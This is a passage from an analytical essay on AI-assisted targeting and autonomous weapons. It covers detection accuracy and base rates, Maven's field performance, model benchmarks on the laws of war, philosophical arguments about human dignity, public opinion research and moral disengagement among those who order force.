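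The last step compares the detection with a target profile, which might specify an armoured vehicle inside a certain area with a confidence above 0.9. Maven Smart System, the programme's decision-support software, shows a potential target in a yellow box, and a person can check the label, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* In an autonomous weapon, the match itself leads to the attack. The match shows only that the sensor data resemble training data with a certain label.

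Targeting software can be wrong most of the time even when its confidence scores are high. According to Air Force Times, Major General Daniel Simpson said in 2021 that an experimental US Air Force targeting system was about 25% accurate in real conditions, while its confidence score was 90%. He blamed the training data. Engineers can adjust the scores to match the accuracy measured in tests, but the adjusted scores are reliable only in conditions that resemble those tests.

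### Why a good detector can flag mostly civilians

Suppose a town has 10,000 adults, 200 of whom are fighters. A system detects 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 5% of the civilians. It therefore flags 180 fighters and 490 civilians, so only 27% of the people it flags are fighters. A manufacturer could still truthfully advertise the system as 95% accurate, because it classifies 95% of the adults correctly, although a system that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate.

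The result depends on three numbers. If p is the share of fighters in the population, d the share of fighters the system detects and f the share of civilians it wrongly flags, then

share of flagged people who are fighters = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

Statisticians call p the base rate. The table keeps d at 90% and changes the other two.

| Fighters among 10,000 adults | Civilians wrongly flagged | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of flagged people who are fighters |
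|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 200 | 1% | 180 | 98 | 65% |
| 20 | 1% | 18 | about 100 | 15% |
| 5,000 | 5% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

Cutting the false alarms to 1% is a large technical improvement, but a third of the people flagged are still civilians. Moving the original system to a place where half the adults are fighters helps more. A commander's choice of where to use a weapon can therefore protect civilians better than a better algorithm can. Some American planners seem to reason this way about a war in the Pacific. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says they might accept software that can detect only that a ship is present, provided civilian vessels have had time to leave the area. Any fishing boat that stayed could be attacked.

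The same arithmetic applies to soldiers. In a town with few fighters, even a sentry who is rarely wrong will suspect mostly civilians. Unlike a sentry, software can examine every adult in the town every day. A human check can remove many of the errors, though less reliably if the checker sees only the video that misled the software. The law sets no percentage for how sure an attacker must be, but a 27% chance that someone is a fighter leaves a great deal of doubt, and the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian to treat that person as one.

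### Accuracy in the field

Reports of Maven's early performance differ widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that a week after combat trials began in the Middle East in December 2017, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of the early detections in Somalia were wrong. Both figures may be correct, because the terrain differed and a system can find most of the real objects in a scene while most of its alerts are false, as in the imaginary town.

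In the most widely quoted figures, reported by Bloomberg in 2024, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. Air Force Times adds that Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which summarises the Bloomberg report, notes that the training data came largely from deserts. These figures are at least two years old, cover the identification of objects rather than of lawful human targets, and do not include the rate of false alarms. CSIS believes that the system has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but the gains it documents are in speed and staffing.

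Unfamiliar surroundings explain many of the failures. Manson found that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of yellow ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms performed poorly in snow and on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. American staff gathered new satellite images and had companies retrain the models overnight, which partly fixed the problem. But Maven still produced ten wrong detections per square kilometre long after the military began using it in Ukraine.

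Camouflage is harder to overcome through training, because the enemy keeps changing it. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company Aero Center builds semi-autonomous drones in Ukraine, told Military Times in a March 2026 article that automatic targeting "allows us to capture less than half of the targets", because the rest are camouflaged. He offered no data, and it is unclear whether he meant targets found or targets hit. Still, a manufacturer has little reason to understate what its products can do. He thinks automatic targeting works well against massed offensives, in which nobody hides the vehicles. His company leaves the final decision to an operator.

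In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Scharre describes how Marines deceived a detection system. American engineers spent days training it on Marines walking around, then challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. All eight succeeded. A human sentry would have wondered why a box was moving, but the system had learned only what a walking person looks like and could not infer what a person might be trying to do. In this case the error only let attackers through, but an enemy could also use decoys to draw fire towards civilians.

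Even perfect recognition would not help if the weapon flies to coordinates from an old database. This appears to have happened at the school in Minab, which stood on land that had belonged to a military compound. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that targeting experts suggested software could compare target lists with public services like Google Maps and alert a person to any mismatch. This automated check might prevent a mistake that people had failed to notice for years.

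### Finding a person and understanding him

Machines already outperform people at some parts of the task, such as detecting that someone is there. Just before one American drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the military later ran Maven on the same video, the software detected the man in less than a second. In Somalia, it detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

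What happens after the detection matters as much. In 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, the Maven software detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, reports that it killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who says they were farm workers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his account and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat is right, the software correctly found the vehicle, and this exposed three civilians to an attack they would otherwise have escaped.

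People also misread what they see when no AI is involved. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, recalls the American strike in Kabul in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, including seven children and an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi. Drone crews had watched men load containers into Ahmadi's car and suspected explosives, but the containers held water. Kraus quotes a Maven team member who asserted that the victims would have lived if the Pentagon had put AI on drone video sooner. Software might have spotted the children near the car, but it could not have identified what was inside the containers, and detecting the containers faster might only have strengthened the suspicion.

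The same problem arises with a farmer whose hoe looks like a rifle from above, or a man digging a hole that could be for a bomb or a drain. Running away is even more ambiguous, because a soldier who flees without surrendering remains a lawful target, but civilians also run from explosions. Telling a fighter from a civilian may depend on what happened ten minutes earlier or on local habits that no sensor records.

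Surrender works only if someone understands the signal. The Additional Protocol protects a person who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", provided he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. In 1991, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island waved white cloths at a drone from an American battleship, and the crew watching the video understood them. Near Bakhmut in 2023, the Russian soldier Ruslan Anitin gestured to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to give up. He and its operators had no agreed procedure, so they improvised one. The operators dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, which led him to Ukrainian lines.

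Engineers could train software to recognise raised hands and white cloth, and to hold fire when it detects them. That would cover the easiest cases, but a wounded man may be unable to lift his arms, and one soldier in a group may surrender while the man beside him keeps shooting. Enemies who learned which signals the software recognises could also fake them. Doing so is a war crime, but it would tempt commanders to switch the safeguard off. There seem to be no public figures on how often any fielded system recognises surrender or mistakes an attacker for someone surrendering.

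### What recent tests of general-purpose models add

Newer models combine images with text and draw on much wider knowledge than a tank detector, so they might interpret context better. Early results were modest. *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a best result of about 65% on one set of images, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model with no special training for the task. Companies have since released much stronger models, so this score is a poor guide to what is possible now.

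A more recent test uses pictures of soldiers treating the wounded. *A doctrine-grounded visual question answering dataset for Tactical Combat Casualty Care* (2026) compares five openly available models on questions with five possible answers. When the researchers swapped the pictures for ones that showed a different treatment, four models' scores fell to between 4% and 14%, below the 20% expected from guessing. This suggests that those models were using the pictures. Phi-3.5-Vision scored 67% with the right pictures and still scored 33% with the wrong ones, so it probably got some answers from the wording. On questions that came with several frames, showing only the first lowered the scores of four of the models by 8 to 13 percentage points. This is relevant to surrender, which a single frame may not show. But recognising a treatment is much easier than judging whether an enemy has surrendered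 or can no longer fight.

Mushkani (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?*, asked twelve people and seven models to describe 100 images of Montreal streets. The models agreed with people more on visible features than on impressions, and they did better where the people agreed among themselves. The study is small and is not about war, but its pattern fits the battlefield problem, where a shovel is visible but the purpose of the person digging is a matter of interpretation.

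Tests of humanitarian law examine the judgement that comes after a person or object has been identified. *WARBENCH* (2026) gave language models 136 military scenarios and scored whether their choices complied with the law. Claude Opus 4.6 did best at 92%, while Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on modest hardware, scored 31%. Disproportionate force made up 38% of all violations, attacks on protected sites 27%, and indiscriminate attacks on civilians 19%. A model's readiness to refuse requests did not predict how lawfully it acted. The small model's low score matters because a cheap drone that has lost its radio link can use only the computer it carries. Even the 92% score does not measure perception, since a model that reads that a man has surrendered does not have to work it out from blurred video.

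A model's compliance with some legal duties is also easier to score than its compliance with others. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) treats any strike on a purely civilian target as an apparent breach of distinction. It treats strikes on dual-use targets, such as a power station that serves both homes and an army, as a grey zone, because their legality depends on proportionality and precautions. Anyone scoring a model on those strikes has to make the same contestable judgement as the model.

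### Whether a machine could ever judge

Critics often combine three different claims: that machines cannot judge context now, that they never could, and that they could judge it but would feel nothing. The field figures are evidence only about the first. They are good grounds for keeping present weapons away from places where fighters and civilians mix, but weaker grounds for objecting to weapons that attack ships in an empty sea. Better software could also make the figures out of date. An opponent of autonomous weapons concedes in a personal essay on ICRAC's website that if technical limits were the central worry, the right response would be regulation and slow deployment instead of a ban.

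In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argue that robots will never be able to reproduce human moral judgement. They begin with the view that no list of rules can capture it. However long the list, following it will be plainly wrong in some case, and a person with good judgement will see this without needing another rule. They argue that such judgement requires abilities like moral imagination, perceiving a fact as a moral reason, or revising one's principles and one's verdicts on particular cases until they fit together. It may also require moral experience, meaning that the choice feels like something to the person who makes it. They hold that robots cannot have these abilities, even in principle.

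This is a serious objection to the written prohibitions in Arkin's governor, but it is less effective against systems that learn from examples. Nobody can write down complete rules for recognising a face, yet trained networks do it using patterns that no programmer had to state. A defender of the argument could reply that a trained network is still a program and therefore a set of rules. But if every computable process counts as a set of rules, the defender must explain why the human brain is not one too. If only rules that people can state count, the trained network is not a set of rules. The argument then rests on the claim that machines must lack moral imagination and the other abilities, which is much harder to prove.

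Learning from examples only partly solves the problem, because the examples need correct answers. The essay on ICRAC's website points out that commanders have little besides past cases to help them decide whether civilian harm is excessive, and that programmers could store those cases for a machine. The machine might then match the usual judgement of military lawyers. It would also copy their mistakes, and it would be least reliable in situations unlike any stored case, such as that of the little girl and her radio in Afghanistan.

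### Whether it matters that a machine feels nothing

Purves and colleagues also make an argument that would apply even if a machine chose its targets perfectly. They imagine a racist who joins the army in a just war because he wants to kill people of the enemy's ethnicity, but who obeys every law and kills only legitimate targets. Most people would still find something wrong with his killing, and from this they infer that a person who kills must do so for the right reasons. They also imagine a sociopath who follows the same rules but does not see harm to others as a reason against anything. An autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath because it does not act for moral reasons. Purves and colleagues consider this a defect in at least one respect, which leaves open whether saving enough civilians could outweigh it.

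Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, find it plausible that robots will lack empathy and other capacities that are indispensable to human moral decisions. Empathy can mean two things. Functional empathy is the ability to work out what someone feels or intends and to act on it, and a machine that detected terror and held its fire would have some of it. Felt empathy means being moved by the other person's state. The rules allowed Orwell to shoot the soldier with the falling trousers, but felt empathy stopped him. Functional empathy alone does not guarantee restraint, since the drone pilots in Kherson had it and used it to hunt people.

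Many soldiers would also fail a test that required them to act for the right reasons. They fire because they are afraid, because a friend has died, or because someone ordered them to, and an artillery crew may know nothing about the people at the coordinates it has received. Purves and colleagues could answer that soldiers are at least able to act for moral reasons and that armies can train them to do so. That difference is real, but how much it protects anyone depends on how often soldiers act for those reasons.

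A defender of autonomous weapons can also argue that the commander supplies the reasons for an attack. A cruise missile has no reasons, but few people think that this alone makes firing one wrong, because the person who launches it may have good reasons. This reply works when the commander knows what the missile will hit. With an autonomous weapon, he has approved only a target profile, and his reasons for attacking tanks may not extend to a tank whose crew is climbing out with their hands up.

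## Whether a machine's decision to kill violates human dignity

Suppose an autonomous weapon did everything the law requires and hit only enemy soldiers. Many opponents would still say that it wronged the people it killed. This is the dignity objection, and better sensors would not answer it. Dignity here means a worth that people have simply because they are human, which limits what others may do to them. The argument has three premises:

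1. An enemy whom the law allows others to kill still has a claim to respect.
2. Respecting him requires that a human being, who can grasp what a life is worth, decide that he should die.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects him as a target, nobody makes that decision.

It follows that killing him with an autonomous weapon wrongs him, even if a soldier could lawfully have shot him the same afternoon.

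The laws of war support the first premise. They let a soldier shoot an enemy but not poison him, cause him needless suffering or mutilate his body. The third premise follows almost directly from the definition of an autonomous weapon, although some critics reply that the commander has already decided. That premise is not true of decision-support systems unless human approval has become a formality. Most of the dispute is therefore about the second premise.

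In the Ukrainian trial near Bakhmut, drones reportedly attacked Russian soldiers with nobody watching. If the account is true and all the dead were lawful targets, a supporter of the dignity objection has to explain how being killed by drones wronged them in a way that being killed by a Ukrainian shell would not have.

### What an attacker still owes an enemy soldier

Peter Asaro, a philosopher and a leader of ICRAC, defended a duty not to automate killing in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012). He thinks attackers owe an enemy an informed and considered human judgement before killing him. Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, explains how Asaro derives this duty from the law. Unlike the rules of chess, the laws of war need interpretation. Under ICRC guidance, for example, a civilian becomes a lawful target only if his actions do enough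 harm, cause it directly, and are meant to help one side against the other. Someone has to weigh the evidence before concluding that a man carrying a box meets all three tests. Asaro infers that the law gives the power to kill only to people who deliberate, so they cannot delegate it to a device that doesn't deliberate.

Dan Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, objects to Asaro's further claim that people who are killed deserve a valid reason. He argues that soldiers have always killed without giving their victims a reason, and that the law does not require them to give one. This is a good argument against a duty to explain, but a weaker one against a duty to have a reason, because a judge who sentenced a man by tossing a coin would wrong him even if the man never found out.

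Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, developed the objection further in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017). He holds that a person must consider whether force is necessary in the particular case, though he does not demand this for every shot. Without any such deliberation, he argues, "death by algorithm" is arbitrary and violates the rights to life and dignity.

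Heyns compares programming a weapon with passing a mandatory death penalty. Human rights law condemns statutes that oblige judges to execute everyone who meets certain criteria, because the legislature then decides on death in advance and in the abstract. He also cites a 2006 ruling by Germany's Constitutional Court, which struck down a law allowing the defence minister to have a hijacked airliner shot down. Neither comparison fits war well. A judge has the defendant in custody and punishes him for what he did, but the laws of war let a soldier kill an enemy for belonging to the other army. The German court was protecting innocent passengers. It accepted that the state could shoot down an aircraft carrying only the attackers, and enemy soldiers resemble the attackers more than the passengers.

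Heyns also thinks an enemy should always have some hope of mercy. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler came upon a crippled Allied bomber and escorted it to safety, although shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross. Heyns admits that targets in modern war rarely have a real chance to appeal to the attacker's humanity, but says autonomous weapons would remove even that possibility. Michael Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, replies that engineers could program a machine to stop when people throw down their arms. Surrendering to it might even be safer than surrendering to soldiers, who sometimes torture or kill prisoners.

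If the recognition worked, Haiden's machine would respect surrender, which the law already protects. Unlike Stigler, it would not spare an enemy who was still a lawful target. But Adam Saxton's *(Un)Dignified Killer Robots?* (2016) follows Walzer in treating such mercy as more than soldiers owe. On that view, an enemy who dies without mercy has lost a chance of being spared, but he had no right to it. A defender of Heyns could compare mercy with pardons. No prisoner has a right to a pardon, yet a state that abolished pardons would deprive every prisoner of the chance of receiving one.

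Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn (2013) start from the philosopher Immanuel Kant's view that things have a price but rational beings have dignity, because they can govern themselves by moral principles. On this view, an attacker must treat his enemy as a rational being. Johnson and Axinn accept that machines sometimes kill people by accident, but they argue that programming one to kill a human treats a rational being "as if it were merely an object".

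In a 2018 post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, asks why the dignity objection to autonomous weapons does not apply equally to a missile or an air strike. Every weapon that kills people ends their ability to choose, so an idea of dignity based on that ability gives no reason to single out autonomous weapons. She also considers an older idea of dignity as high rank, which modern writers extend to everyone. On this view, being killed by something of lower rank might be an insult. But viruses and wild animals would then insult their victims too, which she finds counter-intuitive. A defender could reply that a commander chooses to send the machine, while nobody sends the virus, but then the insult comes from the commander rather than the machine.

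*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* (Kahn, 2022) illustrates this insult with a derelict university building full of rats. Most people would not mind if the university sent in a robot to find and kill the rats. Many would object to using a robot this way against human beings, perhaps because it expresses contempt, as if the enemy were vermin.

Haiden suspects that the machine's lack of consciousness is what troubles people. A sophisticated machine might reason at length about how to preserve life, but it could not feel the weight of taking a life. If so, an attacker would owe his enemy a decision by someone who can feel that weight and has to live with it. This is a stricter requirement than that of Purves and colleagues, who hold that a killer should act for the right reasons, because a person could have the right reasons and feel nothing.

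Haiden finds that this version of the argument does not prove a violation in every case. He imagines a newspaper that sends a critic with no appreciation of music to review a pianist. The pianist could feel slighted, or he could be glad that a widely read critic came. What an act expresses depends partly on how people understand it. It is also unclear why the weapon's consciousness should be the one that matters, since the commander who launches it is conscious.

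### Whether a shell is more respectful

Adam Saxton asks whether infantrymen killed by machine guns in the First World War died with much more dignity than soldiers who might be killed by autonomous machine guns in future. The answer depends on what respect requires, and ordinary weapons differ widely in how well they meet that requirement.

| Weapon | Did anyone decide that this person should die? | Did anyone decide to attack here and now? | Could anyone still spare him? |
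|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle or piloted drone | Usually | Yes | Until the shot or the final approach |
| Shell fired at map coordinates | Usually not | Yes | Until the gun fires |
| Anti-personnel mine | No | No, someone only chose where to lay it | No |
| Autonomous weapon | No | Only within a set area and period | Only if someone is watching and can stop it |

If respect requires a decision about each individual, then under the second premise, most shelling violates dignity as well. Some people would accept this and say that all killing in war violates dignity, but then they have no special objection to autonomous weapons. Others say that only weapons that cause extreme suffering violate dignity, and an autonomous weapon need not cause it. Sharkey concludes that autonomous weapons are against human dignity, but that some other weapons are too.

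Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, in a 2023 article that Haiden quotes, offer probably the best reply. They say the wrong lies in how the weapon selects people, not in what it does to their bodies. A shell does not select anyone, whereas an autonomous weapon attacks a person because he matches its target profile, and nothing in that process can weigh his moral worth. This is a real difference between the two weapons, but it is less clear that being selected this way is worse for the victim. A soldier who dies because he happened to be standing near a set of coordinates received even less attention than one whom a sensor had identified as armed.

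Another reply is that an officer who orders shelling has to decide that today's situation calls for an attack on a particular trench, while someone who activates an autonomous weapon for a week decides much less. But if he releases it for ten minutes over a column of tanks, he knows nearly as much as the artillery officer. This reasoning supports limits on how long and how widely a weapon may search, but it gives little support to a ban on all autonomous weapons.

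Adam Saxton thinks a commander's decision supplies much of what the critics say is missing. A commander must decide to field even the Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun with a fully autonomous mode. This shows that somebody can take responsibility for the deaths, but not that anyone considered whether the particular people killed had to die.

Heyns accepts part of this reply. He imagines a weapon that enters a building and kills only an enemy leader whom a human has identified, sparing the civilians whom a bomb would have killed. He thinks people could still have meaningful control over it if it works in a confined space and strikes soon after launch. But he would consider giving up such weapons if the risk of misuse elsewhere were high enough. Someone who rejected the dignity objection could share this practical worry.

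### Whether the word "dignity" is too vague

People use the word "dignity" in conflicting ways. They say that nobody can take a person's dignity away, and also that concentration camps robbed prisoners of theirs. Sharkey points out that the first sense refers to a worth that every human keeps, and the second to something that mistreatment can damage. Ideas about what dignity requires also vary between cultures and have changed over time.

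The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher (2016) complains that opponents of autonomous weapons often use the word "dignity" merely to express revulsion. He ties dignity to a few rights of individuals, such as freedom from severe humiliation and a minimum quality of life. He thinks civilians have the strongest complaint under this account, because living under unpredictable machines could cause them intense dread, whereas soldiers know what war involves and may have been able to opt out. But weapons controlled by people can also cause dread, as in Kherson, where human drone pilots made residents afraid to hang out their washing.

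Pop recommends dropping the word "dignity" from the debate, at least until people agree on what it means. Sharkey would keep the appeal to dignity as one argument among several, but is more convinced by the evidence that machines cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants. The vagueness may matter less than they suggest, since courts use the ideas of cruelty and injustice even though people disagree about what counts as either. The second premise does not use the word "dignity", and its main problem is that the reasons for accepting it tend to imply that artillery is wrong too.

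In The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons*, military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker argues that armies will probably prefer weapons that can switch between remote control and autonomous operation. When such a weapon killed someone, only the people using it would know which mode it was in, so everyone else could say only that it might have violated the victim's dignity. Baker concedes that a violation can occur without being detected, just as a peeping Tom violates his victim's privacy even if nobody catches him. Autonomous killing may therefore still violate dignity, but a treaty based on that claim would be hard to enforce.

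### If the machine would save more civilians

Kahn argues that respect for dignity can require using autonomous weapons. He imagines an officer fighting a just war who must capture a position to prevent large-scale assaults on the dignity of civilians. The only soldiers available would probably attack civilians on the way. A highly advanced autonomous weapon would be much better at sparing them, so Kahn thinks the officer must use it.

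Kahn reaches this conclusion even if the machine expresses contempt for the enemy soldiers. He distinguishes basic dignity, which protects people's fundamental ability to direct their own lives, from less central forms. Leaving civilians unprotected when one could protect them probably violates their basic dignity, because it leads to their death or injury. Contempt alone does not disable anyone, so preventing the more serious violation of the civilians' dignity comes first.

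Heyns replies that human rights law does not always choose the option that saves the most lives. It forbids torture even when torture might stop a bomb, and it limits mass surveillance even when more of it might prevent an attack. The comparison with torture is imperfect, because a ban on torture spares the prisoner, while a ban on autonomous weapons may not spare the enemy soldier, whom a human may kill instead. In that case, more civilians would die so that a human could decide to kill him. Heyns has other grounds for a ban, including the errors that machines would still make and the difficulty of holding anyone accountable for them. In a case like Kahn's, the argument for a ban has to depend largely on those grounds.

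Kahn's example is also artificial. He acknowledged in 2022 that there were few if any settings in which one could expect autonomous weapons to spare civilians better than well-trained, conscientious soldiers. The officer in his example also has no remotely controlled robot, although a real army that could build the autonomous machine could probably build one. The example shows that dignity does not always count against autonomous weapons, but not that armies will often face such a choice.

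### The dignity of the people who hand over the decision

Dan Saxon agrees with the critics that an otherwise lawful killing by a machine does not violate the dignity of the person it kills. He points out that international courts usually treat killing and degradation as separate wrongs. In 2001 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that murder is not in itself an outrage upon personal dignity. For Saxon, whether dignity is violated depends on how people are treated and why, not on who or what is treating them.

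Saxon thinks the people who lose dignity are the living, who give up responsibility for thinking about killing. He argues that reasoning about hard questions is part of what makes human beings valuable. People develop good judgement by making decisions and reflecting on their experience, and few decisions are more serious than whether to kill. Autonomous weapons would take over these decisions and act too fast for anyone to notice bad reasoning and stop it. Officers could study the data afterwards, but Saxon believes this would not recover the meaning of the decision. Over time, officers would lose the ability to judge such questions themselves.

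Saxon does not object to autopilots, because keeping an aircraft at a set altitude requires little thought about values. He admits that more soldiers may die if humans keep making the decisions to kill, and that machines could spare some of the survivors painful memories.

This version of the argument does not rule out artillery, because gunners and their officers still have to decide when to fire. It also applies to some decision-support systems, because an officer who approves every target on a long list of proposals without thinking about them has given up much the same responsibility.

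Haiden responds to a similar argument by pointing out that people would still make the moral decision to launch the weapon. Generals and politicians are moral agents even though they are far from the battlefield. Saxon could answer that launching a weapon takes much less judgement than the many choices it replaces. A harder problem for Saxon is that soldiers might die to preserve an ability that some of them would gladly give up. Another is that the original complaint was the enemy's, yet he matters in Saxon's argument mainly because somebody else ought to have thought about killing him.

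### When a society values life less

Killing someone with an autonomous weapon can wrong the victim without changing how anyone thinks about human life. The dignity objection would apply even if an army used such a weapon only once and in secret. Conversely, a country could become indifferent to the deaths it causes through air strikes or piloted drones, even when people make every decision.

Besides arguing that a machine's decision to kill wrongs the victim, Heyns predicts that people will have less reason to prevent war if machines do the killing. He argues that societies have learned about the harm killing does from those who experienced it and passed that knowledge on to their children. He has also warned that people may come to see their enemies as pests. Haiden calls the link between autonomous weapons and the devaluation of life speculative, because leaders who respect human rights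 need not abandon them when they acquire a new weapon. He suggests counting and evaluating the deaths that autonomous weapons cause, and making those who launch them justify their decisions. If such measures worked, governments could manage the risk of devaluing life.

Showing that autonomous weapons had made a society value human life less would take evidence from before and after its army adopted them. Commanders might accept more expected civilian deaths for the same military gain, governments might investigate fewer killings or stop counting enemy dead, and voters might care less when civilians died. Researchers would need to compare these changes with those in similar forces that kept using piloted weapons, because a long war can harden people whatever they fight with. There seems to be no study of this kind on autonomous weapons, which armies have only begun to use against people. Experiments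 on whether people dehumanise targets can show how such a change might begin, but not that a whole society has changed.

### What the public thinks

Polls usually find that most people oppose autonomous weapons. The political scientist Charli Carpenter found that about 55% of American adults did. Ipsos, polling in 28 countries for Human Rights Watch, put opposition at 61%. Opponents in the Ipsos poll could give more than one reason, and 66% said that these weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, 53% that they would be unaccountable, and 42% that they worried about technical failures. The pollsters did not tell respondents what an army would use instead, so some may simply have been objecting to war.

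*Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023), an experiment published in *Security Studies*, asked 999 US citizens whether they preferred a remotely controlled drone or an autonomous one for a UN-mandated operation against insurgents. Each participant read one of five randomly assigned versions of the scenario, which varied the risk that each drone would attack the wrong target and who would be responsible if civilians died.

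The participants were at first substantially averse to the autonomous drone, but support shifted quickly and significantly towards it when they learned that it was even slightly less likely to misidentify a target. Telling them explicitly that military leaders would be responsible did not clearly increase support. A follow-up survey measured the same people's sensitivity to violations of human dignity and found only limited evidence that those who were more sensitive were more opposed to the drone.

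The result on dignity is weaker evidence than the result on accuracy. The researchers randomly assigned the risk of error but only measured participants' existing concern for dignity, so any link between that concern and opposition is a correlation. Participants might also have thought that the autonomous drone wronged its victims and still chosen it because it would kill fewer bystanders. Even so, a small gain in accuracy changed many minds, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that most opponents regard killing by machine as absolutely forbidden. An earlier experiment by the political scientist Michael Horowitz also found that Americans' opposition weakened when autonomous weapons were more militarily useful than the alternatives.

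Americans' views might be unusual, and many of these scenarios involved terrorists, whom respondents may be readier to kill by any means. Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Anja Dahlmann therefore ran a preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* (2026) summarises the results. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected opinion similarly in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive of autonomous weapons overall, which may reflect different moral views, but could also reflect trust in their government or caution about criticising its weapons.

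Surveys like these can measure how many people find the dignity objection convincing and what would change their minds, but not whether the objection is sound. Slavery was once widely accepted, and that did not make it compatible with human dignity. Most respondents have also never faced an attack or had to order one, and their answers depend on the alternatives in the question.

Public opinion may still matter legally. The Martens clause, a provision of the laws of war dating from 1899, appeals to "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties don't cover. Campaigners cite polls as evidence that autonomous weapons violate the clause. Relying on polls is risky for them, because the experiments suggest that public support for a ban could fall if the weapons became more accurate than human-operated ones. The dignity objection, if sound, would apply equally to those more accurate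 weapons.

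## How distance and delegation change the people who order force

The dignity objection is about the person killed, but delegation may also change the people who order the killing. A commander who never sees the people he attacks, and who can say that software chose them, might order attacks he would otherwise refuse. The psychological theory behind this fear is older than AI targeting.

### How people avoid blaming themselves

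The psychologist Albert Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, argues that people mostly keep to their moral standards because they would condemn themselves for breaking them. This self-condemnation is not automatic, and people who avoid it can do serious harm while still believing in the standards they are breaking. Bandura calls this moral disengagement and describes eight forms of it. He was writing before the United States armed its drones, so the last column of the table extends his theory to AI targeting.

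| Form of disengagement | One of Bandura's examples | Possible counterpart in AI targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Soldiers see killing as a defence of their country | "This software keeps our troops alive" |
| Euphemism | "Servicing the target" for bombing | A person appears on the screen as a "detection" |
| Flattering comparison | Defenders of the Vietnam War set its destruction against life under Communism | "Soldiers would have killed more people" |
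| Displaced responsibility | Nazi camp commandants said they were carrying out orders | "I followed the recommendation" |
| Diffused responsibility | A group can attribute the harm it does to its other members | Engineers, analysts and commanders each do one part |
| Ignoring the consequences | An arms dealer did not want to know how buyers would use his weapons | A commander launches weapons that send back no video |
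| Dehumanisation | Greek torturers called their victims "worms" | A person becomes a score and a set of coordinates |
| Blaming the victim | Each side treats its own violence as a reply to provocation | "He was behaving like a fighter" |

The idea of displaced responsibility applies best to decision-support systems, because an officer can blame the software's recommendation for his decision. He may do this even if he doubted the recommendation, so displaced responsibility differs from automation bias, which is trusting the software too much. An autonomous weapon makes no recommendation, so its commander can blame it only for what it does after he activates it, though that may be easy if he never learns whom it killed.

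In *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*, an article strongly critical of Israel's use of AI, Radeljić (2026) argues that responsibility for a killing is diffused among designers, data engineers, military controllers and political leaders, so that none of them bears it fully. This is his interpretation, and he does not measure how responsible those people feel. War involved long chains of people before AI, since an artillery strike needs observers, planners and gunners. AI adds people outside the army, such as someone who labelled pictures of trucks years earlier and may not know what the army did with them.

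Disengagement can grow slowly. Bandura describes a prison guard whose job in 126 gas executions was to strap the prisoners' legs to the chair. "I never pulled the trigger," the guard said. At first he thought about the executions when he got home, but eventually they became just another job. An officer who approves targets every day might change in the same way, and a half-hour experiment would be too short to show it.

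Words can also make it easier to harm people. Bandura cites an experiment in which people behaved much more cruelly when the researchers gave aggression a harmless name. But an ugly or evasive name does not prove that a tool makes killing worse. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American planners used a program nicknamed Bugsplat to predict the area a bomb would damage, so that they could reduce civilian deaths.

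The theory of moral disengagement is also limited in war because it applies only when people do things they would normally condemn. An officer who thinks it right to kill enemy soldiers has no need to disengage when he does so, and he may be calm for that reason. His calm is evidence of disengagement only if he has ordered something his own standards forbid.

### What Milgram's experiments found about distance

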